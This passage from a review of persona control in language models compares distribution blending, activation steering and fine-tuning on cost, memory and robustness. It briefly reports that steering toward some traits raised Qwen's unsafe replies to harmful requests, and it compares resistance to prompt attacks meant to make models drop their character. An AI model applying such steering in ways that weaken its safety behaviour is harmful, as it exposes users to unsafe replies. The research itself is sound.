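The method took 11.86 seconds per reply, compared with 11.24 without steering, an increase of about 5.5% that includes the time to predict the coefficients. Adding a trait only requires adding its vector. Steering towards inventiveness and nervousness together gave scores of 87.9 and 44.8 out of 100, almost the same as the scores from steering towards each alone.

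MMLU scores changed by at most one point with steering on. This is weaker evidence than it seems that steering preserves general ability, because the program predicted coefficients near zero on those questions and so hardly steered. A better test would hold the personality fixed while asking the questions, as Li and colleagues did with their tuned models.

Feng and colleagues held the personality fixed when they measured the effect on safety. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave unsafe replies to 25.3% of harmful requests from a standard test set. Steering towards inventiveness raised this to 29.8% and towards carelessness to 29.1%, while steering towards a preference for routine lowered it to 20.5%. The changes are modest, but they come from traits that most developers would consider harmless.

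#### Steering during training

PERSONA computes its vectors with a procedure that Anthropic researchers published in *Persona Vectors* (2025). As Feng and colleagues describe it, a strong language model reads a description of the trait and writes five pairs of contrasting system prompts, a scoring rubric and forty questions. Replies to half of the questions define the vector, and the other questions are used to test it.

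*Persona Vectors* also used the vectors to counter unintended changes in a model's character caused by fine-tuning. Subtracting the vector for an unwanted trait during generation reduced the trait after training, but it also tended to reduce general ability somewhat. Adding the same vector during training and removing it afterwards preserved ability better. This works because the vector supplies the trait during training, so the training data no longer pushes the parameters towards it. The two kinds of control can therefore be used together.

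### Holding a character under pressure

A student who dislikes blunt comments may tell the program to stop being blunt. Developers need to know whether such a request will override the persona, which may or may not be desirable depending on the application.

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues used fine-tuning to train eleven characters, including a humorous one and a deeply caring one, into three open models. Under prompts designed to make them drop the character, the fine-tuned models kept it better than models that relied on a system prompt or activation steering, and their scores on common benchmarks changed little. The comparison did not include blending distributions at decoding time.

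The closest evidence for blending comes from DeAL, whose harmlessness reward withstood a prompt attack much better than a safety prompt did. The reward model scored the text separately, so the attack couldn't instruct it to stop. An expert model or a prompted copy, however, generates text from the whole conversation, including the student's request, so the request can change its output. If both sources in a warm and blunt blend become gentler in response, the blend will too, whatever its weights.

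Blending might help a persona last through a long conversation, because it recalculates the expert's contribution at every token, while a system prompt moves further back in the context as the conversation grows. But the experts in BIG5-CHAT were trained on short posts, and each of its dialogues contains only one exchange, so the expert's influence could also weaken or produce strange text in a conversation of fifty turns.

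### The approaches side by side

The table compares three approaches. It omits prompting because prompting needs only text access. Prompting was often a strong competitor in the experiments above.

| Question | Blending distributions | Steering activations | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the balance | New weights, no training (Shi and colleagues) | New coefficients, even for each turn (Feng and colleagues) | A new run, unless the model has learned to follow weights (Lee and colleagues) |
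| Adding a trait | Another expert, prompt or reward model; one tuned expert per trait in BIG5-CHAT (Li and colleagues) | Another vector (Feng and colleagues) | New data and training; about 24 hours on four GPUs for each 70B run (Li and colleagues) |
| Cost per token | About double for two equal models (*Flexible Realignment of Language Models*); less with small experts | About 5.5% more time per reply (Feng and colleagues) | Same as an ordinary model of that size |
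| Memory | About double for two equal models (*Flexible Realignment of Language Models*); less with shared parameters | One vector per trait (Feng and colleagues) | One model or adapter per balance |
| Access | Token probabilities at every step; five per step in one test (Liu and colleagues) | Inner layers | Parameters during training |
| Long conversations | Not tested | Sessions of eight turns, without a separate test of drift (Feng and colleagues) | Dialogues of ten turns with FATE-5 (Cho and colleagues) |
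| Contrary prompts | Not tested for personas; a harmlessness reward resisted one attack (Huang and colleagues) | Weaker than training (*Open Character Training*) | Stronger than prompts or steering (*Open Character Training*) |
| Side effects on ability | Not tested for personas; a proxy-tuned 70B model trailed direct tuning in mathematics, 32.0% to 51.8% (Liu and colleagues) | Little change, but with almost no steering applied (Feng and colleagues) | None overall with supervised fine-tuning, large losses for some traits with DPO (Li and colleagues) |

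The evidence for blending is strongest on the first two rows and weakest on the last three. Blending best suits a developer who serves many different balances and already has suitable experts. Fine-tuning is the better choice for someone who needs one character for millions of conversations, because blending would add computation to every token for flexibility they wouldn't use. Activation steering is almost as adjustable as blending and needs much less computation, but in the FATE-5 study the dialogue was very unnatural when steering expressed traits strongly.

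A developer who intends to use both methods would need the extra computation for blending only while searching for a good balance. With DeRa or a product blend, the developer could try twenty balances on a few hundred essays, let students choose between the results, and then train one model on output from the winning balance. BIG5-CHAT shows that training on blended output is feasible, although it used a single blending strength, chosen in advance, and didn't report a search.

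### Access to probabilities in commercial models

Blending requires only a model's output probabilities, but a commercial service may not provide them. The DExperts test on GPT-3 Ada had probabilities for 100 tokens at each step, but when Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, they received log probabilities for only five. They still improved GPT-3.5's answers to questions about recent events, using experts based on a 7B Llama 2 model.

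A list of the model's five most likely words suits a short factual answer, because the right name is often among them. A persona is harder, since a polite commercial model's five most likely words may all be polite. The developer would also have to request one token, blend it, and send the longer text back for the next. A 200-token comment would take 200 requests, and the service would have to accept a partial reply as a starting point.

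The tokenizers have to match as well. Liu and colleagues point out that companies often publish their tokenizers even when they keep the model private, so others can build a small expert with the same vocabulary. A provider could remove all of these obstacles by running the blend on its own machines and letting customers set the weights. Customers would not need to see the probabilities, but they could use only the experts the provider accepted.

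None of these blending experiments used a reasoning model, which writes out a long train of thought before it answers. With such a model, a developer could blend the personas throughout or only in the final answer. Blending throughout would let the persona influence the substance of the advice, such as which flaw in the essay matters most, but the results for neurotic models in mathematics suggest that this could harm the reasoning. Blending only the answer would leave the reasoning intact and avoid running every expert on thousands of hidden tokens. It would also limit the persona to the wording of conclusions that the unblended model had already reached.
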